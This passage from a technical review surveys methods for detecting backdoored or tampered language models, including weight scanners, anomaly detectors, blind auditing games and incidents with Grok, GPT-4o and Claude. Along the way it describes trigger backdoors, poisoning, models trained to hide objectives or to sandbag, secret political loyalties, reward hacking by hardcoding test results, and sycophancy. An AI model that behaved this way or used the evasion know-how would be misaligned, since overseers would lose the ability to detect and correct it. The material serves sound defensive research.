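If the true false-alarm rate is a, the chance of getting no alarms on 13 independent clean models is (1 − a)¹³. The highest rate that still leaves a 5% chance of this is

a = 1 − 0.05^(1/13) ≈ 0.206

So the actual false-alarm rate could be as high as about 21%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, if 1 in 1,000 models were malicious, only about 0.4% of the scanner's alarms would be correct. The actual rate may well be much lower, but showing that it is below 1% would require testing about 300 clean models without a false alarm.

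One of the 13, Llama-2-13b-chat, nearly triggered an alarm because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology," made it give very similar answers to unrelated questions. If it had crossed the threshold, the upper limit would have been about 32%. The reported scores for the clean models cover only the test for fixed replies, not the test for insecure code.

The choice of clean models matters as much as their number. Bullwinkel and colleagues report no results for harmless models that had learned a fixed response to a phrase. Petrowitsch and colleagues' controls suggest that such models would be the difficult case. The scanner looks for this behaviour, so it would probably flag a shop's assistant that answers every message beginning with "RETURNS" with the same legal notice.

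### Training a detector on harmless defects

A scanner that learns from known backdoors may fail on new ones. *Weight Oracles* (Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) therefore describes a scanner trained without any known backdoors. The scanner is a 3-billion-parameter language model that takes the weights of a much smaller network as input. Each row of a weight matrix takes the place of a word in the input, with a label for the matrix it belongs to. A question about the network follows, such as whether it has dead neurons.

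The researchers generated about 4,400 small networks for training, with ten kinds of harmless defect, such as a single token having too much influence on the output. They then asked the language model 13 questions about each of 100 new networks, half of them backdoored, and combined the answers into an anomaly score. The score's AUROC was 0.93, where guessing gives 0.5. The threshold that caught 94% of the backdoored networks flagged 20% of the clean ones.

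A harder test used backdoors from four kinds of attack. The table compares the oracle's AUROC with that of two simple statistics: the total size of the weights and a measure of the attention matrices that carry information between positions.

| Attack | Size of weights | Attention statistic | Weight oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger at the start of the input | 0.410 | 0.927 | 0.889 |
| The same, trained to look normal to known statistics | 0.396 | 0.802 | 0.822 |
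| Trigger at the end of the input | 0.475 | 0.516 | 0.744 |
| Trigger at the start, with much weaker backdoor training | 0.595 | 0.445 | 0.774 |

The attention statistic outperforms the oracle on the attack it suits but is close to chance on two others, while the oracle does reasonably well on all four. An examiner who can't predict the attack would prefer the oracle. The oracle can also assess a network without a clean counterpart for comparison, unlike GPT-6 Astra in the Alan Turing Institute's experiments.

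Because the oracle was trained to recognise harmless defects, it would presumably also give a high score to a harmless network that has one, which is a drawback for separating ordinary from malicious changes. Kabra and colleagues acknowledge that it detects statistical signs that accompany backdoors rather than the backdoor mechanism itself. The networks they used had only about 2,000 parameters, and they expect that feeding in complete weight matrices would become impractical beyond a few million. A language model with billions of parameters would therefore need some form of compression, which nobody has tested for this purpose.

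### Judging one output at a time

Mechanistic anomaly detection, which Paul Christiano proposed in 2022, examines new outputs as they arrive instead of trying to find the backdoor in advance. The examiner first collects trusted examples, which are inputs on which the model is known to behave normally, and records the model's internal activity on them. The examiner then checks whether the model produced each new output in a similar way. If it didn't, a person or another tool investigates, even if the output looks fine.

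For example, an image classifier can label an image "airplane" because it detected wings or because it detected a checkerboard pattern that an attacker used as a trigger. The label may be correct in both cases, but the internal processes differ. The examiner can notice this difference without understanding either process, so the task is easier than explaining the whole model.

In an early, simple version of this idea, researchers at Anthropic trained linear probes in 2024 to detect when "sleeper agents", models with a planted backdoor, were about to misbehave. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the reported AUROC was above 0.99. The researchers trained some of the probes only on generic pairs of contrasting texts that contained no information about the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues object that such methods need prompts that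 activate the backdoor, which an examiner doesn't have. This is a serious problem for scanning but a smaller one for monitoring, because the attacker eventually supplies the prompt.

The probes' success may depend on how those particular models learned their backdoors. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* warns that models from another family, or models that an attacker has trained against a known probe, may not produce the same signal.

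### Alice, Bob and the hard questions

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested many detectors on models with less dramatic faults. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B to answer questions on subjects such as arithmetic, city populations and the sentiment of a text. The models learned to answer correctly when the prompt mentioned Alice, but to use a faulty rule of thumb, which sometimes gives the right answer, when it mentioned Bob. The detectors were given only trusted examples from Alice and had to tell Bob's prompts from hers.

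With only two names, a detector could succeed by recognising the name. To guard against this, the experiment was also run with 16 names that behaved like Alice and 16 that behaved like Bob. The trusted examples used four of the Alice-like names, and the test used the other 12 and 12 Bob-like names. Detection was harder on most subjects, often much harder, so some of the apparent success with two names had come from recognising them.

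Their standard detector used the Mahalanobis distance,

d(x) = √((h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ))

where h is the activation for the new input, μ is the average activation over the trusted examples, and Σ is their covariance matrix, which describes how the numbers normally vary together. The formula measures each deviation relative to normal variation. If one number usually varies by 0.1 and another by 10, a deviation of 1 is ten standard deviations for the first and only a tenth of one for the second.

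Other detectors used SAE features, estimates of how much each part of the model affected the answer, and several other measures. Detectors did better than chance on average, but none worked for both models on all subjects. One of the better ones, which could also use unlabelled test data, averaged an AUROC of 0.936 on Mistral and 0.791 on Llama. Detection was generally easier on arithmetic than on other subjects. On Llama's other subjects, average scores stayed below 0.8 and many were close to chance. These included populations and sentiment, where the model had definitely learned to treat Alice and Bob differently.

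On Mistral, the same detector scored 0.926 even on questions where Alice and Bob give the same answer. Mechanistic anomaly detection is meant to catch such cases, which a check of the outputs alone would miss.

Combining several of these detectors may not help much, because they tended to fail on the same subjects. The Mahalanobis distance and another measure based on activations had a correlation of 0.97. A probe modelled on the sleeper-agent work, trained to separate common misconceptions from correct statements, did substantially worse than the original probe. Johnston and colleagues conclude that such detectors may be useful where mistakes do little harm but aren't ready for high-stakes uses.

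A detector that measures distance from harmless examples could also miss harmful requests containing a trigger that switches off refusals. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* reports that a harmful request with a trigger produces activations close to those of harmless requests and far from those of the same request without the trigger.

Even a feature that detects a trigger perfectly may not cause the behaviour that follows. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examines models with a harmless backdoor, a fixed phrase that makes them continue English text in French or German. With the trigger known, SAE features separated prompts that contained it from other prompts almost perfectly, but some of these features did not control the language switch. Suppressing other features in the residual stream did prevent it. An examiner therefore has to change a feature and observe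 the result before concluding that it causes the behaviour. A feature that detects a trigger is also no evidence of malice, since this backdoor only changed the output language.

### Asking whether trusted examples explain an answer

An attacker can train a model so that its activations look normal even when the backdoor is active. For this reason, *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) tests whether a new answer depends on the same weights as the trusted examples do, instead of comparing activations.

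Their method makes many slightly altered copies of the model's weights. For each copy w, it computes the loss on every trusted example z, written ℓ(z; w), and on the new input x paired with the answer ŷ that the original model gave. The score is

score(x) = average over trusted z of Cov(ℓ(z; w), ℓ(x, ŷ; w))

where Cov is the covariance over the altered copies. In practice, the researchers usually replace it with the correlation, so that inputs with large swings in loss don't dominate. A low score means that the trusted examples don't explain the answer. The method is an adaptation of influence functions, which researchers normally use to estimate how much a training example affected a model's behaviour.

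Suppose three altered copies change the loss on a trusted geography question by +0.2, +0.1 and −0.3. If they change the loss on a new geography answer by +0.4, +0.2 and −0.6, the correlation is 1, and the two answers probably depend on the same weights. If the changes on the new answer are instead +0.4, −0.5 and +0.1, the correlation is 0.

A backdoor should produce low correlations because it must not disturb normal use. An attacker who changed the weights in directions that damage normal answers would make the model visibly worse, so a stealthy backdoor has to rely mostly on directions that leave normal answers unchanged. Small disturbances to the weights in those directions change the triggered answer but not the answers to the trusted examples.

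On BackdoorBench, a collection of attacks on image classifiers, the method achieved an average defence rating of 0.93 across seven attacks and four datasets, compared with 0.83 for the next best method. On language models, it consistently reached an AUROC of at least 0.98 across several kinds of backdoor, including in models whose makers had disguised the activations. These results are much better than those for the quirky models, but they come from different tests, so they don't show that the method would succeed on Alice and Bob.

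The method needs the suspect model's weights and a small trusted set, but no training data or reference model. A harmless skill that the trusted examples never use could also depend on directions that don't affect those examples, and would then look like a backdoor. Lyons Keenan and colleagues provide some evidence of this when they report that the method also detects images unlike those in the trusted set, which they consider an advantage.

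### Watching an adapter for sudden spikes

Sometimes the examiner trusts the base model but not an adapter that someone else made for it. Subtracting the base model from the adapted model then only gives back the adapter, with its legitimate and possibly malicious changes mixed together. *LoRAScan* (Obidov, Guo and colleagues, 2026) looks for malicious inputs by monitoring the adapter while it runs.

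At every token of the prompt, LoRAScan measures the activation after the adapter's matrix A has compressed it. If M is the largest magnitude and m the average, the spike score is

s = M × log(1 + M/m)

The score is about 24 when the largest activation is 10 and the average is 1, but only about 7 when every token has an activation of 10. A high score therefore requires an activation that is large and limited to a few tokens, as expected from a short trigger.

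Before anyone uses the adapter, LoRAScan runs it on trusted prompts from a general collection of instructions. It keeps the 5% of places in the model where the adapter's spike score varies least, and averages the scores there after converting them to standard deviations. It then sets the threshold at

threshold = median + λ × typical distance from the median

where both figures come from the trusted prompts, and λ controls how strict the test is. A prompt that exceeds the threshold gets no answer.

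Obidov and colleagues tested 75 adapters from a standard collection of backdoors, across five families of models. LoRAScan rejected 98.49% of the malicious prompts, and they describe its error rate on clean prompts as small. Rejecting individual prompts lets a company keep using an adapter it can't fully trust, whereas a scanner would only flag the adapter to be discarded. But a harmless adapter might well spike too if it has learned to react strongly to a short piece of text, such as an abbreviation that calls up a hospital's discharge form.

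### When ordinary use moves away from the trusted set

All these monitoring methods use trusted examples in place of a reference model. An examiner could run a reference model on any new input to see what normal processing looks like, but trusted examples show this only for inputs similar to them. A harmless request on a new subject and a request with a trigger can therefore both look abnormal.

Johnston and colleagues built this problem into their experiment by taking the trusted questions from the easiest quarter and the test questions from the hardest. This split is realistic because people can check a model's answers to easy questions more reliably. On one set of science questions, the shift was far larger than they had intended. Over 99% of the correct answers were "true" in the trusted set, while over 99% were "false" in the test set. A detector trained on the trusted set could flag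 an honest "false" because that answer was so rare in its training examples.

Even a moderate shift in ordinary requests can cause many false alarms. Suppose that anomaly scores follow a bell curve and the examiner sets the threshold to flag 1% of ordinary requests. If the company later starts selling to accountants and the average score rises by one standard deviation, the monitor will flag about 9% of ordinary requests, even though the model hasn't changed. For a service with a million requests a day, daily false alarms would rise from 10,000 to about 92,000.

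LoRAScan may have this problem from the start, because people download adapters for specialised work, while the trusted prompts come from a general collection. Setting the threshold with prompts from the adapter's intended field would help, as long as the examiner can find some that don't come from the adapter's publisher.

An examiner may be able to tell drift from tampering. Lyons Keenan and colleagues compared how the losses on different images moved together in one image classifier, and found that backdoored images and merely unfamiliar ones formed separate clusters. An examiner who had already collected examples of harmless drift might therefore recognise new cases of it. The change log can also help, because a rise in alarms on the day of a product launch has an obvious innocent explanation.

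The examiner can also add recent requests to the trusted set, but someone has to check them first, because an attacker who knows about the updates could send prompts containing the trigger until the monitor treats them as normal. The initial examples also need checking, since they record how the suspect model behaves and it may already be compromised. If someone had altered the model to favour one supplier in every answer about purchasing, unchecked examples would include that bias, and the monitor would treat it as normal.

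## Blind audits of models with planted behaviour

Somebody has to interpret a probe score or a ranked list of words, and they may get it wrong. Blind audits test this interpretation. A red team gives a model a hidden behaviour, and a blue team receives the model and a set of tools and has to find the behaviour without knowing what it is. An AI agent can replace the blue team, which lets researchers repeat an audit with different tools. People can't audit the same model twice because they know the answer after the first audit.

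### The hidden-objective audit

Developers often train a language model using a reward model, a second network that scores its answers. In 2025 Marks and colleagues gave a model the secret objective of pleasing reward models, trained it to conceal this, and had four teams investigate the model. Three of the teams found the objective, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues report in *AuditBench* (2026).

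SAEs contributed to this result. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that teams identified the objective by inspecting which features were active, and that SAEs were one of several techniques in the audit. The outcome therefore doesn't show how much the teams owed to SAEs. The audit also included no harmless models, so it couldn't measure how often a team would accuse one. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) adds that asking the model directly never worked under realistic conditions.

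### The sandbagging game

The UK government's AI Security Institute then ran an audit that did include harmless models. The audit looked for sandbagging, in which a model hides its abilities during tests. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), the red team prepared two models that underperformed unless the input contained a password, and three harmless ones. It also trained harmless oddities into some of the five, partly so that the blue team couldn't win just by detecting fine-tuning.

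The blue team had the weights of all five models and a weak but trusted reference, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In phase one, the team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and apply linear probes for deception. In phase two, it had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models. The table shows the probability the team assigned to each model being a sandbagger.

| Model | What the red team did | Phase one | Phase two |
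|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagger: imitates a weaker model on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagger on hacking tasks only; overuses double negatives | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Harmless: overuses double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Harmless: sometimes switches language while reasoning | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Harmless: a copy of the reference with extra layers that do nothing | 95% | 95% |

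In phase one the team judged only Oak correctly. It accused all three harmless models of sandbagging and considered only Cedar fit for deployment. The team probably exaggerated its probabilities, because winning required assigning at least 90% to a sandbagger and at most 50% to a harmless model. But exaggeration doesn't explain why it gave a sandbagger the lowest probability and a copy of the trusted reference the highest.

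The blue team found Yew suspicious partly because it repeated commands that had already failed, but the reference model would also have done this. Yew's extra layers made it look like a larger model, so the team expected it to perform better. Comparing the two models' weights would have shown that Yew was a copy of the reference, but the rules forbade trying to identify a suspect's original model.

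The probes were more accurate about Cedar than the team was, showing raised deception scores on many tests even though Cedar's answers looked innocent. However, the double negatives in Baobab and Oak also raised the probes' scores. The team could see the cause but had no clean way to correct for it, so they gave the probes little weight. This is direct evidence that a harmless habit from fine-tuning can cause false alarms in a method that reads a model's internals.

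In phase two, the team trained models on a single correct answer to a test, because a model that is hiding an ability should then improve sharply. This exposed Cedar and made the team less suspicious of Maple. But Baobab also improved, by 10 percentage points on a science test, so the team continued to accuse it. The team ran out of time to train Yew, or to train Oak on the hacking tasks. In a later check, Oak gained about 35 points on those tasks. The team reached the correct verdict on two of the five models.

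Taylor and colleagues tried SAEs only after the auditing game, when they knew which models were sandbagging. Both sandbaggers had active features for programming errors, hedging and refusal, which might have made an auditor suspicious. But in the unmodified Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, from which the red team had made both sandbaggers, the most active feature during the tests concerned refusing unethical requests. The model had refused nothing, and an auditor could easily have misread this feature as a sign of sandbagging. The researchers say they "remain largely divided" on how useful SAEs would have been.

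### AuditBench

For a larger test, Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, a secret preference for Russia's interests and scepticism about AI regulation. They planted each behaviour using either example conversations or synthetic documents that described it, then used one of two methods to train the model not to confess. Combining the behaviours with each planting and training method produced 56 models. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, chatted with each one, usually with one extra tool, and then made ten guesses about the planted behaviour. The audit counted as a success if any guess was right.

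| Tool added to ordinary chat | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Choosing the first words of the answer, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools use only text. One of them, text completion, makes the audited model continue a passage outside its chat format, and another makes it write what a user might say next. A helper model supplies a varied set of inputs and returns all the results. Without the helper model, these tools did no better than ordinary chat.

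Making a model write the user's messages can reveal what it was trained on, and Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner also exploits this. One planted behaviour was to give only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. When the agent used a tool that made the models write user messages, they invented users who claimed to work at Anthropic, and the agent found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another. None of the internal tools helped the agent find it.

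Internal tools raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on models trained on synthetic documents with the weaker training against confession. They brought no real gain on models trained on conversations, and with the stronger training against confession they reduced success by between 3 and 4 percentage points. SAEs and the logit lens were of little use overall. SAEs did help with one model that was sceptical about AI regulation, raising the agent's successes from 1 to 8 out of 16 runs. But activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations, led to success in 14 runs, and choosing the first words with a helper model led to success in 15.

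Sometimes a tool found the right evidence but the agent still failed, which Sheshadri and colleagues call the "tool-to-agent gap". One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test results into its code. SAEs showed features for the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Steering models towards honesty made the agent's investigations worse, because the steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have and the agent followed these false leads. A more capable agent might well do better with the same tools.

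### Comparing outputs

An auditor who also has a reference model can compare the two models' answers without looking inside either. *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of doing this on pairs of models, using each model's answers to 1,000 real user prompts. In the simpler method, a language model describes how each pair of answers differs, a program groups similar descriptions, and a language model summarises each group. The other method passes the answers through a separate model with an SAE and looks for features that are active more often on one model's answers. It doesn't use the suspect model's own activations.

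The two methods did about equally well. Both detected that a model fine-tuned on risky financial advice gave harmful advice, even though it did so on only 3.4% of the test prompts. Only the simple method detected that the model's average answer had shrunk from 496 tokens to 68. Both also detected an ordinary change that Google hadn't documented in a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which used tables in 13.9% of its answers, compared with 0.7% for the stable version.

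Google DeepMind's "diffing agent" chooses its own prompts to compare two models. It initially assumes the models are identical, questions both over at most ten turns, and reports a difference only if it holds up in repeated tests. To measure how much access to the second model helps, the researchers gave one model subtle behaviours, such as using the opposite indentation in Python code whenever a prompt mentioned an animal. The diffing agent almost always did better than an agent that could question only the altered model. It was better at identifying what had changed than what triggered the change.

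Both teams also tested a version of Gemma 2 9B that secretly assumes the user is a woman, and neither detected the assumption. Instead, they found real side effects of the fine-tuning, such as shorter and less detailed answers. Google DeepMind attributes the failure to the test model, which it suspects the training had damaged. This is still a problem for an examiner because the side effects were easier to see than the behaviour that mattered. Kempf and colleagues later checked their prompts and found that the model had never stated its assumption in its answers, so comparing those answers could not have revealed it.

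### Narrow secret loyalties

Lamerton and Roger tested behaviour that is deliberately hard to provoke. They trained Qwen 2.5 models of three sizes to encourage extreme acts, such as political violence, that would benefit one particular politician, but only when the user already holds extreme views that would help this politician. They also trained the models to refuse when the user lacked such views or favoured another politician. The models showed the planted behaviour in about 70% of new conversations that met the condition, and in at most 2.5% of conversations that did not.

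The auditors used five techniques that need no access to activations, including direct questions and having the model write the user's messages. They worked with different amounts of advance knowledge.

| What the auditor knew | Loyalty found in the main models |
|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% |
| The above, and the condition that activates this one | 0% |
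| Secret loyalties exist, and which politician benefits | 0–17%, depending on technique and model |

Each percentage for a single technique and model comes from only 30 answers, so a true rate of up to about 10% could still produce a zero. Petri, which uses longer conversations, also couldn't reliably tell the loyal models from the originals until it had both the politician and the condition, which left little to discover.

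Checking the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger diluted the poisoned conversations with ordinary ones and had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate how concerning samples of the mixture were. When 12.5% of the data was poisoned, five of the seven samples with the highest rating were poisoned. At 3.125%, one of the three samples with the highest rating was. A developer can run this check on its own records, but a customer usually can't. Lamerton and Roger left internal methods to later work.

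### What looking inside adds

In these audits, examining a model's internals helped most when its answers looked normal. Cedar is the clearest case, where probes detected something that neither the transcripts nor the prompts had revealed. Kempf and colleagues think access to activations could plausibly have exposed the hidden assumption about the user's gender. Chatting with the model is enough to find behaviours such as flattery, which appear in ordinary answers.

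Some of the advantage of internal methods may come from the reference model. The internal tools in AuditBench examined the suspect on its own and did poorly, while the Activation Difference Lens, which subtracts a reference model's activations, helped an agent considerably. But a reference also helps methods that use only outputs, such as adversarial decoding, which exaggerates the differences between the two models' logits as the suspect generates text. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* reports that SVD truncation, an internal method, did no better than adversarial decoding on AuditBench's document-trained models. An examiner with a reference should therefore start by comparing outputs, which is simpler, and then look inside for behaviours that the chosen prompts may never provoke.

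Internal evidence also seems more useful for choosing what to ask a model than for deciding whether it has a planted behaviour. In the successful audits of the model sceptical of AI regulation, SAE features about governance suggested a topic, and the agent confirmed the bias by asking the model about it.

### False accusations

AuditBench's main audits, like the hidden-objective audit, included no harmless models. Its scoring also doesn't penalize wrong guesses, so an agent can succeed with one right guess and nine wrong ones.

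| Audit | Harmless models | Accusations against them |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden objective (2025) | None | Not measured |
| Taylor and colleagues | Two harmless fine-tunes and a padded copy | 3 of 3, then 2 of 3 |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | None in the main audits | Not measured |
| Google DeepMind | Pairs of identical models | Few |
| Lamerton and Roger | Three unmodified models | None with the five techniques; some with Petri |

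The absence of accusations in Lamerton and Roger's main test is less reassuring than it looks, because they read every answer the automatic judge had flagged and removed the mistakes. They could do this because they knew exactly what the planted loyalty looked like. When Petri was given both the politician and the condition, the smallest unmodified model gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of its conversations, compared with 40% for the trained version. An auditor who already suspected this loyalty could therefore have wrongly concluded that the unmodified model had it.

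Only the sandbagging game required auditors to clear harmlessly fine-tuned models of suspicion, as an examiner of a deployed model must. Its result can't serve as a general false-alarm rate because it comes from one team auditing models that an opponent had designed to look suspicious. In an easier practice round without that kind of deception, the same team flagged none of the three harmless models.

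### Whether planted behaviours are too easy to find

The main objection to all these audits is that researchers usually plant behaviours by narrow fine-tuning, which may leave clearer traces than real faults do. Minder, Slocum and colleagues had already found that these traces fade when the training also includes ordinary data.

Szablewski and colleagues tested the objection directly. They planted three harmless behaviours, such as a preference for Italian food, in two models of about 1 billion parameters each, using seven training methods adjusted so that the behaviour appeared about equally often with each. Internal methods still found the behaviour much more easily in some versions than in others. It was often harder to find when the researchers had mixed it into the developer's original training data, and generally hardest in distilled models, which had learned it by imitating the answers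 of another model with the behaviour. An attacker could use either approach, the first by poisoning the training data. SAEs gave so little valid signal that the researchers left them out of the main results.

Crude training can also make a behaviour harder to find. *How to Train Your Model Organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) re-examined 19 of these models. The logit lens tended to reveal more of the planted behaviour in models that had kept more of their general knowledge (correlation 0.76) and more of their ability to hold a conversation (0.61). With so few models and only three behaviours, the correlations may partly reflect other differences between the training methods. But they are a reason to doubt that narrow training always makes interpretability tools look more effective than they are.

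*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) studied odd behaviour that models already had, rather than planted behaviour. For example, Gemma 3 27B misread a short random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". An agent then had to predict whether such edits would change a behaviour, with or without access to an interpretability tool. Activation oracles, SAEs and a tool that describes activations in words did not improve its predictions. The result was the same with agents from three companies.

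Karvonen and colleagues suggest that planted behaviours are easier to find because they often involve a concept that is active inside the model but absent from the prompt, such as the secret word in a guessing game. Natural behaviours are usually caused by something in the prompt. The tools' descriptions nearly always included both the cause and the behaviour, but almost never the causal link between them. Predicting the effect of an edit is a different task from finding a hidden objective, so the study doesn't show that sparse autoencoders would fail in an audit.

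The objection matters less for tampering than for accidental faults, because an intruder also plants behaviour on purpose. A hurried intruder who fine-tunes a model on a few thousand examples would produce a model much like these test models. If Karvonen and colleagues are right, a concept that is active when nothing in the prompt explains it could help an examiner tell trained-in behaviour from a model's natural quirks, but it would not help tell malicious training from approved training.

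## Cases from deployed systems

Researchers who plant a behaviour in a model know what they planted, but when a public chatbot suddenly behaves oddly, outsiders can't tell whether someone altered it, and the company may not know at first either. Companies publicly explained several such incidents in 2025, so it's possible to ask what comparing weights or activations would have added. Outsiders have had little means of checking those explanations.

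### Four changes to Grok's instructions

Grok is a chatbot that answers questions on the social network X. Elon Musk owns both X and Grok's developer, xAI. In February 2025, users asked Grok who spreads the most misinformation on X and told it to show its reasoning. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that the reasoning mentioned an instruction to ignore sources claiming that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. xAI's co-founder Igor Babuschkin confirmed to users that an employee had added the line to the system prompt "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation" (Fortune, 2025). xAI then removed the line. Users could read the prompt, so nobody needed to inspect the model to find the change.

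On May 14 Grok began to mention a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa when answering questions about baseball, taxes and a picture of a dog. When users objected, it apologised and then raised the subject of genocide again. The next day, in a statement that VentureBeat printed, xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" of the system prompt, made at about 3:15 a.m. The company said the change directed Grok to give a specific answer on a political topic and had bypassed its review process for prompts. xAI promised to publish its prompts, stop employees from editing them without review, and have people monitor Grok's answers around the clock. It didn't name the person responsible or publish the wording of the change.

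If this account is right, Grok's weights were the same before and after the change. Their hashes would match, and subtracting one set from the other would give zero. The Activation Difference Lens would also show no difference unless the examiner ran each version with its own system prompt. Features for South African politics would then probably be active on a question about baseball after the change but not before. That would show that the instructions caused the answers, but an examiner would need both prompts to make this comparison, and could just read them.

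Comparing weights would have been more useful in April. In tests that month, Grok no longer named Musk and Trump as major sources of disinformation, although xAI claimed that the prompt hadn't changed. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) suggests that xAI may have fine-tuned the model or adjusted its output probabilities. Different weights would have supported the fine-tuning explanation, and an examiner could then have looked for what the training had changed. Identical weights would have pointed to another cause, such as a filter or the posts that Grok draws on.

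Over the July 4 weekend, xAI changed the prompt itself. It instructed Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased, and not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims if it could substantiate them. Users again complained of a political tilt. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) describes an answer in which Grok called electing more Democrats "detrimental" and cited the conservative Heritage Foundation.

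Changes to Grok's prompt in May and July both gave its answers a political slant. The May change broke xAI's rules, while the July change was company policy. An activation comparison would presumably find political features in both cases but would not show that the May change was unauthorised.

A system prompt can substantially change a model's political answers without any change to its weights. Anthropic (2026) tests its models with 1,350 pairs of requests that ask for the same thing from opposite political sides, and another model grades whether the two answers are similar in depth and quality. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 86.2% without a system prompt and 95.7% with the one on Anthropic's website. Its successor, Sonnet 5.5, scored 97.9% without a prompt. Adding the prompt to Sonnet 5 therefore raised its score by 9.5 points, nearly as much as the 11.7 points from replacing the model.

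On July 8 Grok began to praise Hitler and call itself "MechaHitler". xAI blamed an update to code upstream of Grok rather than the new prompt. The update had gone live at about 11 p.m. the night before and brought back outdated instructions. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that xAI's engineers found the responsible lines by running ablations, which means removing parts of the instructions and observing what changes. They identified three passages, including one that told Grok to reflect the tone of the post it was answering. With these instructions, Grok repeated extremist views from users' posts.

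xAI described the cause as "independent of the underlying language model", in a post quoted by KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025). Hashes of the weights, recorded before and after the update, could have backed up that claim. They would not have explained the behaviour, whereas the ablations did, and for a few lines of readable text this is probably faster and more reliable than interpreting activations.

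It is harder to say whether xAI had authorised this change. Someone at xAI presumably approved the code update, but apparently nobody intended to restore the old instructions. A letter from the Office of Senator Hickenlooper, *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), asked what checks xAI had introduced after May and whether it had followed different procedures for its May and July updates. xAI could answer these questions only from its records.

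### The flattering version of GPT-4o

OpenAI released its sycophantic update to GPT-4o on April 24 and 25, 2025. ChatGPT began to praise almost any idea, and VentureBeat (2025) reports that it supported delusions. On the night of Sunday, April 27, OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous model, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the model's sycophancy to a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to produce answers that earn high rewards, so adding a reward can change which answers training favours. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main reward and 0.5 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. The honest answer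 scores higher on the main reward alone, but if training adds the two rewards, the flattering one scores higher, by 1.5 to 1.3. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. In its first account, which Willison (2025) quotes, the company had blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

The update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests required for deployment measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update and later called this the wrong decision.

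Comparing GPT-4o's weights before and after the update would have shown only that OpenAI had trained the model further, which the company already knew. Comparing activations might have shown more. When Anthropic compared an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the final one, features for factual explanations had become more active on a sycophancy test, and the model had become less sycophantic. The same comparison for GPT-4o might have found that those features had become less active.

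But Anthropic used prompts written to test for sycophancy. On random chat questions, the features that changed most mainly concerned the format of the conversation, such as the colon after a speaker's name. OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its release process, so it could easily have compared activations on the wrong prompts and missed the problem. It also released the model despite testers' doubts. A flattery feature among those that changed most would have been more specific evidence than the testers' feeling that something was off, but OpenAI would still have had to weigh it against good test results and users' approval.

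### Three faults in serving Claude

In August and September 2025, three infrastructure bugs at Anthropic accidentally changed Claude's answers. The first began on August 5 and sent some requests to the wrong type of server. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code while this bug was active had at least one message misrouted. The routing was "sticky", so later messages in a conversation tended to go to the same wrong server. Some customers therefore got poor answers repeatedly while others saw nothing unusual. An attacker who diverted selected customers to another model would produce much the same pattern.

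The compiler bug had a longer history. Claude computes the probabilities of the next token with 16-bit numbers, but the compiler for Google's chips converted some steps to 32 bits. Different steps then sometimes ranked different tokens as most probable, and the most probable token was dropped. Engineers added a workaround in December 2024. In late August 2025 they rewrote the code to remove the cause and took the workaround out. This exposed a second bug, in which a fast, approximate method for finding the most probable tokens sometimes returned completely wrong ones.

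This bug is hard to detect with interpretability because the error arose after the model's last layer. The weights were correct, and the activations leading up to the first wrong token were also correct, apart from rounding. A probe, an SAE or a crosscoder would have examined a model that was working normally. The activations would differ only after that token, because the model reads its own earlier tokens as it continues.

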